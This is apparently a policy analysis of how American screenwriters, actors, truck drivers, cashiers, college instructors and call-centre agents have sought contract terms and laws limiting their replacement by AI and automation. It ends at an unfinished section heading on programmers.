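The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents American screenwriters, struck for 148 days in 2023. Screenwriters' work does not use their faces or voices, so the guild bargained over who counts as a writer. Under the 2023 terms, according to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI is not a writer and nothing it produces counts as literary material. Unpublished AI text also cannot be treated as source material when determining pay and credit.

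The definition matters because studios pay much less for a rewrite than for an original script. Without this rule, a studio that pays $150,000 for an original and $50,000 for a rewrite could generate a poor script for a few dollars, hire a writer to fix it and save about $100,000. The writer might also have to share the credit, on which residuals depend. Under the contract, the person who fixes a generated script is its first writer and gets the full terms, so the studio can still generate a draft but has no financial reason to.

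A studio must also tell writers when material it gives them contains AI-generated text, and it cannot require them to use AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

These terms do not explicitly ban filming a script that no human worked on. Copyright law is a stronger obstacle. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that only a human can be an author, so a studio might struggle to stop others from copying a script written entirely by AI.

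The 2026 contract kept these rules and added little. If a company licenses scripts, or productions based on them, to train a commercial AI system, it must notify the guild and, on request, discuss the licence. The guild can ask about payment for writers but cannot insist on it or veto the licence. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary of terms fairly light on AI.

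The guild had used much of its leverage on health insurance. Jobs had declined and treatment costs had risen 13% a year since 2019, according to the WGA's account of the deal, which brings in $280 million of new money from the companies. The most useful clause for employment may be one that doesn't mention AI. Under it, more pay-television and streaming series must have two writers, besides the one running the show, working on the production during filming.

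### From contracts to statutes

Union wording has since appeared in state law. California's Assembly Bill 2602, which SAG-AFTRA sponsored, applies the test of a "reasonably specific" description to performers with no union to bargain for them. New York's definition of a synthetic performer closely follows the union's contract for commercials, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

| Law | What it does | Position in December 2026 | Does it cover performers who resemble nobody? |
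|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Gives people a property right in their voice as well as their name and likeness, and can make sellers of cloning tools liable | In force since July 2024 | No |
| California, AB 2602 | Voids a contract term letting a replica do work the performer would have done in person, if it does not describe the uses and the performer had no lawyer or union | In force since January 2025 | No |
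| California, AB 1836 | Requires the heirs' consent for replicas of dead performers in films, programmes and recordings | In force since January 2025 | No |
| New York, Fashion Workers Act | Requires a model's express consent for a replica | In force since June 2025 | No |
| New York, synthetic performer law | Requires advertisements to disclose synthetic performers | In force since June 2026 | Yes, but only requires disclosure |
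| Federal NO FAKES bill | Would give everyone a right to control digital replicas of themselves | Not passed | No |

New York's disclosure law is the first state law on computer-generated human performers in advertising, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026). It covers figures that seem to be human performers but are not recognisable as any real person (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York State of Mind*, 2026). The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, so a large advertiser could treat it as a minor expense. An advertiser that makes the disclosure may still replace every actor in the commercial. SAG-AFTRA publicly backed both this law and the one for models, according to *New York Governor Signs Bill Requiring Disclosure of AI-Generated Performers in Advertising*, published by the advertising trade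 body 4A's.

Tennessee's law, by contrast, came out of a campaign by the music industry. Both chambers passed it unanimously.

The federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, has the widest support but has achieved the least. Its sponsors reintroduced it on 20 May 2026, the fourth version in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. Donaldson (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by unanimous voice vote on 18 June, and that it would make people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorised replicas. Hollywood, the record industry and major technology firms all support it, according to S&P Global (2026). Companies have reason to do so because a clear right to license a voice gives them something to buy, whereas a limit on synthetic performers would cost them money.

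Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, then blocked the bill on his own on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

### Copyright, for those without a contract

Illustrators cannot use likeness laws, because image generators imitate their drawings, not their faces. In January 2023 the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt over the use of their work in image generators. Judge William Orrick let the main copyright claims proceed in August 2024. But copyright protects particular pictures, not a style, so a new picture generated in an illustrator's style may replace a commission she would have received without copying anything the law recognises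 as hers.

Courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is legal. The main question is whether it counts as fair use, an American copyright exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled that ROSS Intelligence could not claim fair use for training a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries. The Writers Guild and SAG-AFTRA had joined a brief supporting the winning side. But the court distinguished that tool from generative AI, and two California judges had ruled for AI developers in June 2025, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

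One of the California judges, Vince Chhabria, nevertheless thought that such training would often be illegal, because it could flood the market with works that compete with the originals. The writers suing Meta in that case lost because they had not produced evidence of this harm. This argument is the closest copyright law comes to treating substitution as a wrong. But it protects the market for existing works, so an illustrator who won on it would get damages or a licence fee and could still lose future commissions to AI.

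In the largest payment so far, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, because it had downloaded pirated copies, not because its models might replace writers. Under the judge's reasoning, a developer that bought the books and scanned them would have owed nothing for training on them.

Copyright also protects the owner of a work, who is often not the person who made it. Studios own most film scripts, so in December 2024 the Writers Guild had to ask the heads of seven entertainment companies to act against AI developers. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over images of their characters, and any damages will go to the studios. Translators often can't sue for infringement either, because American law lets a client own the copyright in a commissioned translation from the start if both sides sign a contract saying so. The same rule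 covers commissioned illustrations that accompany another author's text.

Yet translators report more damage than most. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had lost work because of generative AI. Members chose whether to respond, so those with grievances were probably over-represented, but the survey predates much better models.

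As a first step, creators have asked legislators to help them find out whether a developer used their work. The TRAIN Act, a federal bill, would let copyright owners who believe in good faith that a developer copied their work subpoena its training records, according to WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence*. If the developer refused to comply, courts would presume it had made copies. The guild also endorsed an earlier bill requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. Congress has passed neither bill.

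A case against the speech company Lovo suggests that likeness law serves voice artists better than copyright does. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage say anonymous online clients paid them $1,200 and $400 to record scripts and assured them that the recordings were for limited private use. They later found Lovo selling clones of their voices under invented names. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of their copyright claims, since copyright covers a recording and not the voice itself. He allowed their claims for breach of contract and under the state's laws on likeness and deceptive business practices.

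### Fame, strikes and the studios' need for people

Fame helps to pass likeness laws. Tennessee named its statute after Elvis Presley, and more than twenty artists joined two senators in 2026 to promote the NO FAKES and TRAIN bills, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Welch Hold Roundtable with Over 20 Artists*. A likeness right is worth most to people whose faces sell tickets. But fame does not explain the contracts, which also protect extras and television writers. Extras have places that replicas cannot fill, and writers, whom few viewers could name, have rules that stop generated drafts from lowering their pay.

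Union power explains the contracts better, and it helps explain why illustrators and translators have nothing similar. American labour law lets employees bargain together over pay, and film actors and screenwriters usually count as employees. Most illustrators and translators are freelancers, so an agreement among them on rates or conditions can break the law against price-fixing. In 1997 the Federal Trade Commission ruled against an association of conference interpreters for setting members' fees. Fashion models won a consent law without a union, through a campaign led by an advocacy group, the Model Alliance. That law gives models a right over their likeness, but no group without a union has won a limit on synthetic replacements.

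Having a union is not enough either. The Animation Guild, which represents many of the artists who draw Hollywood's cartoons, reached a deal in late 2024 without a strike. Its members got notice of AI use and consultation about it, but no right to refuse to use it. Animation studios can send drawing abroad, as they have for decades. In 2023 live-action studios had no comparable way to finish films without the actors, who had joined the writers on strike.

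The unions have been less combative since. Actors approved their 2026 contract with 91.42% of the vote, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), but only about 19% of eligible members took part, and a walkout never seemed likely (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026). Screen Daily reported that 4,738 writers voted on their contract, compared with about 9,000 after the 2023 strike. Both unions also accepted four-year contracts instead of the usual three-year ones, so film and television actors and writers are unlikely to have another chance to strike over AI until 2030, and studios may need them less by then.

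## Truck drivers: human-operator bills that governors vetoed

Actors won their AI rules by stopping film production. American truck drivers could not easily do the same, because most are not in a union and many would still be available to carry freight during a strike. The International Brotherhood of Teamsters, the best-known drivers' union, has instead asked state legislatures to require a trained person in every self-driving truck. Legislators in California and Colorado passed four such bills by large majorities, and governors vetoed all of them.

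### Four bills and four vetoes

When the campaign began, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already kept driverless trucks off the road. It let companies run driverless cars but excluded autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds, originally because heavy vehicles do more damage in a crash. In January 2023, after years of industry lobbying, the DMV held a workshop on lifting the exclusion, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2286* (2024). Assembly Bill 316, which the Teamsters sponsored, would have taken that decision away from the DMV.

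| Bill | Who had to be in the truck | Final votes | How long the rule would last | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | A human driver | Senate 36–2, Assembly 69–4 | At least five years | September 2023 |
| California AB 2286 | A trained operator, qualified to drive the truck | Senate 31–3, Assembly 70–1 | Until at least 2030 | September 2024 |
| Colorado HB25-1122 | A holder of a commercial driver's licence, watching the road and ready to intervene | House 55–9, Senate 27–8 | No end date | May 2025 |
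| Colorado HB26-1286 | The same | House 59–4, Senate 27–8 | Until September 2031 | May 2026 |

Fines under the Colorado bills started at $1,000 and doubled with each offence after the second, so a company's tenth offence would have cost it $512,000. The 2026 version exempted the crash-absorbing trucks that follow road crews, which the state's transport department already runs without drivers.

The argument for the California bills was partly about whether the DMV could be trusted as the regulator. The committee's analysis described how the DMV had let Cruise, a robotaxi company, expand its service despite a run of incidents. The DMV did not suspend Cruise's permit until 24 days after one of the company's cars drove over a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, when it learned that Cruise had not shown it the whole video. The League of California Cities and the highway patrol officers' association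 backed AB 2286. Truck makers, technology companies and chambers of commerce opposed it.

In his *AB 316 Veto Message* (2023), Governor Newsom argued that the DMV already had the power to regulate heavy vehicles. He did not say that drivers were unnecessary, and he told the state's labour agency to study the effect on jobs. He also faced pressure from his own business development office, which said the bill would drive companies out of the state, according to KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Require Humans in Autonomous Trucks*. His *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024) pointed out that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy autonomous vehicles.

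Governor Polis relied more directly on safety. CDLLife's *Colorado governor vetoes bill to require a CDL holder* (2025) quotes his 2025 letter, in which he wrote that "Driver error is the leading cause of accidents" and argued that a mandatory driver might hold back technology that would reduce it. In 2026 his office suggested limiting the rule to oversized vehicles, school buses and hazardous cargo, but that proposal failed, according to the Miami Herald's *Gov. Jared Polis' first vetoes of year include social media warrants bill* (2026). The narrower rule would have fit the harm explanation much better than the bill did, since it kept people where a crash would be worst, but it would have protected few jobs.

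Colorado's transport department and State Patrol both testified against the 2026 bill, while the Teamsters and the state's union federation testified for it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1286* (2026). Senator Larry Liston, a Republican sponsor, said the Teamsters had approached him about the 2025 bill. A rail union also supported that bill. Its state director, Carl Smith, told senators that driverless trucks would give the railways' main competitor "an unfair advantage", TSS Colorado's *As autonomous vehicles proliferate, Colorado officials debate the need for more regulation* (2025) reported.

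All four bills had more than the two-thirds support needed to override a veto. But California's legislators had not overridden one in over forty years, according to Land Line's *California governor again rejects limitation on autonomous trucks* (2024), and Colorado's 2026 session had ended by the time Polis acted. The large majorities are weaker evidence of support than they look, because a legislator who expects a veto can please the union without harming the industry, especially when the governor has already vetoed a similar bill.

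### How many jobs?

The campaigners' job figures are hard to reconcile. In 2023 Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, head of the California Labor Federation, estimated that removing drivers would cost the state 250,000 jobs. Teamsters officials put the number of commercial truck drivers in California at about 200,000, so her estimate must have included other workers. In August 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) gave the union's figure as around 400,000 jobs, while Carscoops' headline was *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026). By then the dispute also covered lighter vehicles, which may explain some of the difference.

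The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2026) told Colorado senators that the country was short of 78,000 truck drivers. It also cited a federally funded study which found that automating long-haul trucking would raise total American employment by an average of 26,400 to 35,100 jobs a year. Because this is a net figure for the whole economy, many drivers could still lose their jobs while people elsewhere gain new ones.

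### Keeping a rule and winning one

The DMV's old exclusion still protected truck drivers while Newsom was vetoing the bills, but it ended on 28 April 2026. Under the new rules, a company must test heavy vehicles for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can apply to run them commercially, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also present a structured argument that its vehicles are safe. Police can now report a driverless vehicle's traffic violations to its manufacturer.

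The Teamsters sued on 5 August, calling the rules "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*). They allege that the California DMV failed to assess the economic effects properly or allow enough public comment. The complaint about public comment looks weaker, since the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones* lists a public hearing and several comment periods. Days after the suit, the DMV issued its first testing permits for heavy trucks to Aurora and Kodiak (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

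A narrower bill, Assembly Bill 33, would have banned driverless deliveries of goods to homes and businesses, but it has sat on the Senate's inactive file since September 2025. Bills to require drivers failed that year in Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and Texas. Jenkins (2026) reports in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that Alaska's House unanimously passed such a bill in 2026, but it stalled in the Senate. The public seems sympathetic, as 79% of Californians in a poll the Teamsters cited wanted a human operator in self-driving delivery vehicles.

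Drivers have been far more successful at blocking other people's bills than at passing their own. By May 2026, unions tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had blocked proposals favouring driverless vehicles in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland (Bloomberg Government, *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls*, 2026). In Massachusetts, the governor dropped a provision to legalise driverless taxis after a union representing more than 70,000 app drivers objected (Wilkins, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, 2026).

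Passing a bill is harder than blocking one, partly because a bill must survive every stage and its opponents need to win only once. A bill with a 70% chance at each of four stages, such as a committee, two chambers and a governor, becomes law only 24% of the time. The same union can therefore look powerful in New York and weak in Colorado, depending on what the law already allows. Truck drivers are at a particular disadvantage because most states already permit driverless trucks.

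### Whether the machine is safer

The best safety data are for cars. In a 2025 study, researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Although the researchers work for the company, they used crash reports that federal rules require it to file. Modest errors in the comparison could not explain so large a gap.

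The study's findings don't transfer directly to trucks, because it covered ordinary streets, whereas freight moves mostly on motorways, at higher speeds and in vehicles that take much longer to stop. Most of the industry association's 145 million autonomous miles were also driven by cars. Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston only in May 2025, and less than three weeks later it put people back in the cabs, as the Teamsters (2025) pointed out. PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, had asked for this, so it is evidence of caution and not of a known failure.

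Polis's point about driver error also applies less to truckers than to other motorists. In 2020, investigators recorded at least one driver-related factor for 32% of truck drivers in fatal crashes, compared with 55% of car drivers, according to the committee's analysis. In 63% of fatal truck crashes, the critical event was another vehicle, person or object in or entering the truck's lane. A driverless truck might brake sooner than a human driver would, but so might a human-driven truck with automatic emergency braking.

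Deaths are too rare for testing to show whether driverless trucks are as safe as human drivers. Americans suffer roughly one road death per 100 million miles. If human drivers covered California's 500,000 test miles, the chance of no deaths would be about 99.5%. For a driverless truck ten times as deadly, it would be 95%. To be 95% confident that its trucks are no worse than the human average, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. Ten trucks making the 480-mile round trip between Dallas and Houston every day would take about 170 years to cover that distance, and a thousand trucks would take less than two. Injuries are far more common, so a difference in injury rates can show up after a few million miles.

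Even if autonomous trucks turn out to be safer than human drivers, requiring a human operator could still be justified if it made them safer still. But people are poor at monitoring machines that rarely fail. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver at the wheel had been looking at her phone.

If a driver costs 90 cents a mile, 100 million miles cost $90 million. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at around $13 million, so drivers would have to prevent about seven deaths over that distance to justify their cost on lives alone. The average for all traffic is about one death. This estimate is crude because it leaves out injuries, treats the whole wage as a loss to society even if the driver could find no other work, and ignores other things drivers do, such as using the fire extinguishers they carry on a burning tyre. Even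 so, a general human-operator mandate is hard to defend on safety grounds once the machine matches a good driver, though a rule for fuel tankers or school buses might be justified.

### Why train crews have a two-person rule

American freight train crews have the protection that governors refused truck drivers. Crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two by the 1990s, mainly through bargaining between railways and unions, and railways then began to want one-person crews. In July 2013, a crude oil train left parked for the night by its only crew member rolled into the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people.

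The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person crew minimum in 2016, but admitted it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were less safe. Under President Trump, it withdrew the proposal in 2019 and declared that states could not set minimums either. A federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2021, and the agency adopted the rule under President Biden in 2024. Railways challenged the rule in court, but it was still in force when Rinehart wrote about the rail rules in 2026.

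The rule has exceptions, including some for small railways, and a railway can apply to run one-person trains if it assesses the risks. The evidence for the rule remains thin. Europe's one-person crews are a counterexample to the need for two people, and a second person would not necessarily have prevented the Lac-Mégantic disaster, where the fatal mistakes included setting too few handbrakes. But a conductor can help in an emergency by uncoupling burning wagons or walking the train to find a fault.

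The evidence of harm is therefore no better for train crews than for truck drivers. But most freight trains already carried two people, so the rule preserved an existing practice and did not force any new product off the market. Truck drivers, by contrast, were asking states to add a person to vehicles whose commercial purpose is to travel without one. The train crew rule also came from a federal agency, so it did not need a state legislature's approval or a governor's signature.

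### Federal override

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law. The federal government traditionally sets safety standards for how vehicles are built, while states decide who may drive them, so states have been free to require a human driver. Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, wants Congress to override state laws that require one. The House transportation committee has advanced a bipartisan road-funding bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, that includes elements of his framework. If the override became law, Alaska's bill and any later Colorado one would have no effect.

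The broader effort to override state AI laws has gone less smoothly. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order with the same aim. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and officials to consider withholding some broadband money from states that had them. It also called for a federal law to replace state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety and states' own use of AI, but it named no exception for work.

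The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. In March the White House sent Congress its recommendations, including that states should not unduly burden the use of AI for things that would be lawful without it. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and states have kept legislating. Vermont, Maine and Rhode Island banned AI therapy after the order, and California passed its September package.

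If Congress adopted the White House's test, some protections would be much more exposed than others. The ban on practising law without a licence would probably survive because it applies to people as well as software. So would the core of the Illinois therapy act, because an unlicensed human may not offer therapy there either. The act's limits on what licensed therapists may do with AI would be at greater risk, as would Nevada's stricter limits, because a therapist may lawfully do the same things without AI. California's rule against relying solely on software to dismiss workers has the same weakness, as do the laws on insurers' refusals, although a 1945 federal law generally leaves insurance to the states unless Congress specifically says otherwise.

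The proposals would be harder to apply to staffing rules that never mention AI, such as California's nurse ratios and Rhode Island's checkout law. They would be harder still to apply to union contracts, such as a film studio's agreement with its actors, because the proposals target state laws.

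## Cashiers, college instructors, call-centre agents and programmers

Unlike truck drivers, who need a commercial licence, cashiers, college instructors, call-centre agents and programmers usually need no licence, so they cannot rely on an old rule against unlicensed work as lawyers do. Cashiers in Rhode Island and community college teachers in Illinois have nevertheless won their own laws. Call-centre agents have only a Californian law that gives rights to their customers, and programmers, the best paid of the four, have no law specific to them.

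### Cashiers and the one-to-three rule

Rhode Island's law took three attempts, and the bill became weaker each time, according to Legal Newsline. The 2023 bill required one staffed lane for every self-checkout machine and allowed a shop no more than eight machines. The 2025 bill required one lane for every two machines, with a limit of six machines. The version that Governor Dan McKee signed in June 2026 requires one lane for every three machines and sets no limit on machines. A shop with six machines would have needed six staffed lanes under the first bill and three under the second, and will need two when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

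An employee watching the machines may not run a till at the same time. The ratio does not apply before 8 a.m., after 8 p.m., or during emergencies and severe weather alerts (Rosenquist and Stilley, *From Long Beach to Providence*, 2026). A first violation brings only a written warning. Later violations bring a daily fine equal to what the best-paid clerks earn in a four-hour shift, up to $500. The Senate's version in May set the fine at eight hours' pay, up to $1,000.

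If clerks earn at most $20 an hour, the fine is $80 a day, while staffing one missing lane from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. costs $240. A shop could save money by breaking the rule and paying the fine. The stronger deterrent is the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which a shop also breaks if it fails to correct a violation.

The cashiers' union, Local 328 of the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), was central to the campaign. McKee held the ceremonial signing at the union's offices and thanked its members for "getting this bill over the finish line". Senate President Valarie Lawson, who also leads the state's largest teachers' union, sponsored the bill in the Senate. Legal Newsline found that Lawson and the House sponsor, Megan Cotter, had each received $500 from the UFCW. Donations that small can't explain much, but having a union leader preside over the Senate must have helped.

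Supporters openly wanted to save jobs. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed* (2026), Cotter called the bill "a jobs issue" and said that self-checkouts push cashiers into part-time work and onto public assistance. Lawson talked more about service, especially for elderly customers who wait for an overworked employee to fix a machine. The law also requires at least one self-checkout to meet federal accessibility standards.

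Opponents replied that checkouts have nothing to do with health or safety. The state's food dealers' association complained that hardware shops and pharmacies could still use the machines as they liked, and cited a survey in which 44% of grocery shoppers preferred self-checkout and 77% thought it faster. Tracy Anthony of Clements Marketplace, a small independent grocer, said the shop had not cut checkout staff after installing machines, and that the ratio would force it to switch machines off and leave customers waiting when cashiers called in sick. Many shoppers do want a cashier, so the service argument supports requiring every shop to keep a staffed lane open, but the three-to-one ratio goes well beyond that in a large shop.

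The argument about theft is weaker. UFCW (2026) says thefts are 16 times more likely at self-checkouts than at staffed tills. That closely matches the findings in a Californian bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 442* (2025), that shops lose 3.5% of sales at self-checkouts and 0.21% at staffed tills. But those losses are "shrink", meaning goods that go missing for any reason, including honest scanning mistakes. Taxpayers lose some sales tax, but shops bear most of the cost, so they already have a reason to prevent theft without a law. A shop loses about $33 more on every $1,000 of sales it moves from a cashier to a machine, and grocers that install the machines anyway presumably save more than that on wages.

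Three Californian cities acted before or on the day Rhode Island's law passed. Long Beach's ordinance took effect in September 2025, Costa Mesa's in April 2026 and Santa Ana's in June. The ordinances require one employee to monitor each group of three self-checkout machines, at least one staffed till and a limit of 15 items at self-checkout. They also cover drug stores. Penalties reach $1,000 per employee per day, which would be much harder for a shop to absorb than Rhode Island's fines.

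The union has lost more often than it has won. A statewide bill failed in California in 2024. Its successor, Senate Bill 442, passed the Senate but stalled in an Assembly committee in August 2025, after grocers argued that it would raise food prices (Miller, *California Grocery Prices Could Rise if This Self-Checkout Bill Passes, Grocers Argue*). Bills in Connecticut and Washington State died in 2026. Even in Oregon, where petrol attendants kept their jobs for seventy years, a union proposal to limit each shop to two self-checkout machines never reached the 2020 ballot.

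### Why an old machine counts

Self-checkouts were common long before ChatGPT, and they mostly hand the cashier's work to the customer. They belong here because legislators face the same choice as with AI, between an employer who can save wages with a machine and workers who will lose hours. A failed 2024 California bill covered both self-checkout and other "consequential workplace technology" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1446*, 2024).

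The Rhode Island law may nevertheless be better at limiting self-checkout than at limiting the AI systems that replace it. It applies to stations where customers scan, bag and pay for their groceries. A shop that uses AI cameras to bill customers as they walk out has no such stations, so it could argue that the ratio doesn't apply.

### College instructors

Teachers in American state schools need a licence, but college instructors generally don't. Colleges and their governing boards set the qualifications instead. Illinois used those qualifications to keep AI from taking over courses at its community colleges, which are public colleges that mostly offer two-year degrees and job training.

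The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0201*, in force since 1 January 2026, requires college boards to ensure that every course has a human teacher, "an individual" who meets the state's qualifications for faculty. A course may not use AI "as the sole source of instruction" in place of a faculty member. Instructors may still use AI to supplement their teaching.

The bill originally said that a course could not use AI in place of its primary instructor. A Senate committee rewrote the ban, adding the word "sole" and the permission for instructors, according to the bill's history in Illinois General Assembly's *HB1859* (2025). The House passed the original 87 to 17, and the Senate passed the new version 46 to 12.

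The law keeps a person in charge of each course but doesn't limit how many students that person teaches. Suppose 1,200 students take introductory accounting in classes of 30, and each instructor teaches five classes. The college needs 40 classes and eight instructors. If AI does the marking and answers most questions, the college might put 120 students in each class. It would then need only ten classes and two instructors, and it would still comply with the law.

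The bill's sponsors gave two reasons for it. Representative Abdelnasser Rashid talked about education "rooted in human interaction" and hoped to extend the rule to universities, according to Illinois House Democrats' *Bill protecting higher education standards from AI passes the Illinois House* (2025). Senator Mike Porfirio said it would protect teachers' jobs. The Center Square's *Banning AI instruction in college could stifle innovation, IL lawmaker says* reported that Representative Paul Jacobs, who voted against the bill, thought it too vague to work.

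It is less clear which groups outside the legislature pressed for the Illinois law. In California, which acted first, faculty organisations pressed for similar laws. Sabrina Cervantes, who wrote a 2024 law for community colleges, thanked the Faculty Association of California Community Colleges for working on it with her (Office of Assemblymember Sabrina Cervantes, 2024). Porfirio's office cited that law as a precedent. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 928, also by Cervantes, which requires all faculty at California State University, including part-time and temporary staff, to be people. The university's faculty union sponsored it. A teachers' union sponsored another new law that requires employees and contractors in public schools to be people.

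These laws came before much replacement had happened. KALW's *New bill would halt AI from replacing Cal State professors* (2026) found few examples of Cal State trying to replace faculty with AI, although it had signed, and later renewed, a $17 million contract with OpenAI. CalMatters' *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* (2026) reported that Kevin Wehr, who leads the faculty union's bargaining team, worried about "closing the barn door after the horse has already gotten out". No legislator had opposed the bill by then.

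Acting early probably made the laws easier to pass. A ban on driverless trucks threatens companies that have spent years building them. A rule about who teaches at public colleges applies only to the state's own institutions, not to private colleges or companies that sell online courses, and OpenAI can still sell its tools to the public colleges. Potential opponents therefore had little to lose.

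### Where jobs are already disappearing

Call-centre agents and programmers have more evidence of harm than college instructors do. Worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the last eight of Revelio's 70 quarter-end readings since 2009.

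The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell about 4%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 early in 2026, according to government figures reported by the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). This is a modest decline, and AI may not be the only cause. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that American companies were still hiring quickly at overseas call centres in August, so some American agents may be losing their work to people in other countries.

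*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence on young workers. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI and tracks employment using payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, while in the other three-fifths it grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This happened mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they pushed more of them out. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

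The researchers call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations had begun to diverge before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and national surveys show a smaller one. But the pattern holds when they leave out computer occupations and technology firms, and it is concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. AI probably caused part of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports the same split by age among customer service representatives, with employment holding steady for older ones.

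### A right to reach a human

The main federal proposal for call-centre agents is the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced in July 2025. It would have the labour department list companies that move call centres abroad, and would bar them from federal grants and guaranteed loans. *US Senators Propose Bill to Mandate the Right to Human Customer Service* (Mitchell, 2025) explains that whoever or whatever answered a call would have to disclose its location and whether it was AI, and transfer the customer to a call centre in the United States on request. Companies could still let AI answer every call first.

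The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day of its introduction and had gone no further by June 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025). No reason is on the public record, and most bills in Congress die in committee without being voted down. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, later blocked the bill on digital replicas. The call-centre bill also targeted both companies that send calls abroad and companies that give them to software. The agents had little organised support. The Communications Workers of America backed the bill, but KAWC's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Keep Call Centers and Customer Service Jobs* (2025) describes the union as representing thousands of call-centre employees, in an industry of about three million.

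The same union did better in California by seeking a right for customers. It sponsored Assembly Bill 1609, the "Right to Human Customer Service" Act, which Rick Chavez Zbur introduced in January 2026. Almost everyone has been stuck in a phone menu, so the bill could appeal to far more people than the agents. Its supporters also had to show only that people want a way past chatbots, not that chatbots give worse answers.

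Newsom signed it on 28 September. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may not pass a chatbot off as a human, and must give customers a simple way to ask for a person during business hours. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. An early version allowed five minutes, according to testimony against the bill by the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). Business groups still objected to the later version, arguing that it would raise costs and could make service worse, according to CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026).

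For agents, the law has three gaps:

- **Location.** The human may be an employee, a contractor or any other representative, in any country. A company can meet the 15-minute target from Manila.
- **Demand.** The law keeps work for people only when customers ask for them. If a company takes 10,000 six-minute calls a day, its agents spend 1,000 hours on the phone. If the chatbot satisfies eight customers in ten, the agents need 200.
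- **Enforcement.** Only public prosecutors can sue, for up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A company that follows "commercially reasonable" standards designed to comply has made its good-faith effort.

Even so, the law guarantees that large companies will keep some people on the phones, which the federal bill has yet to do.

### Programmers never asked

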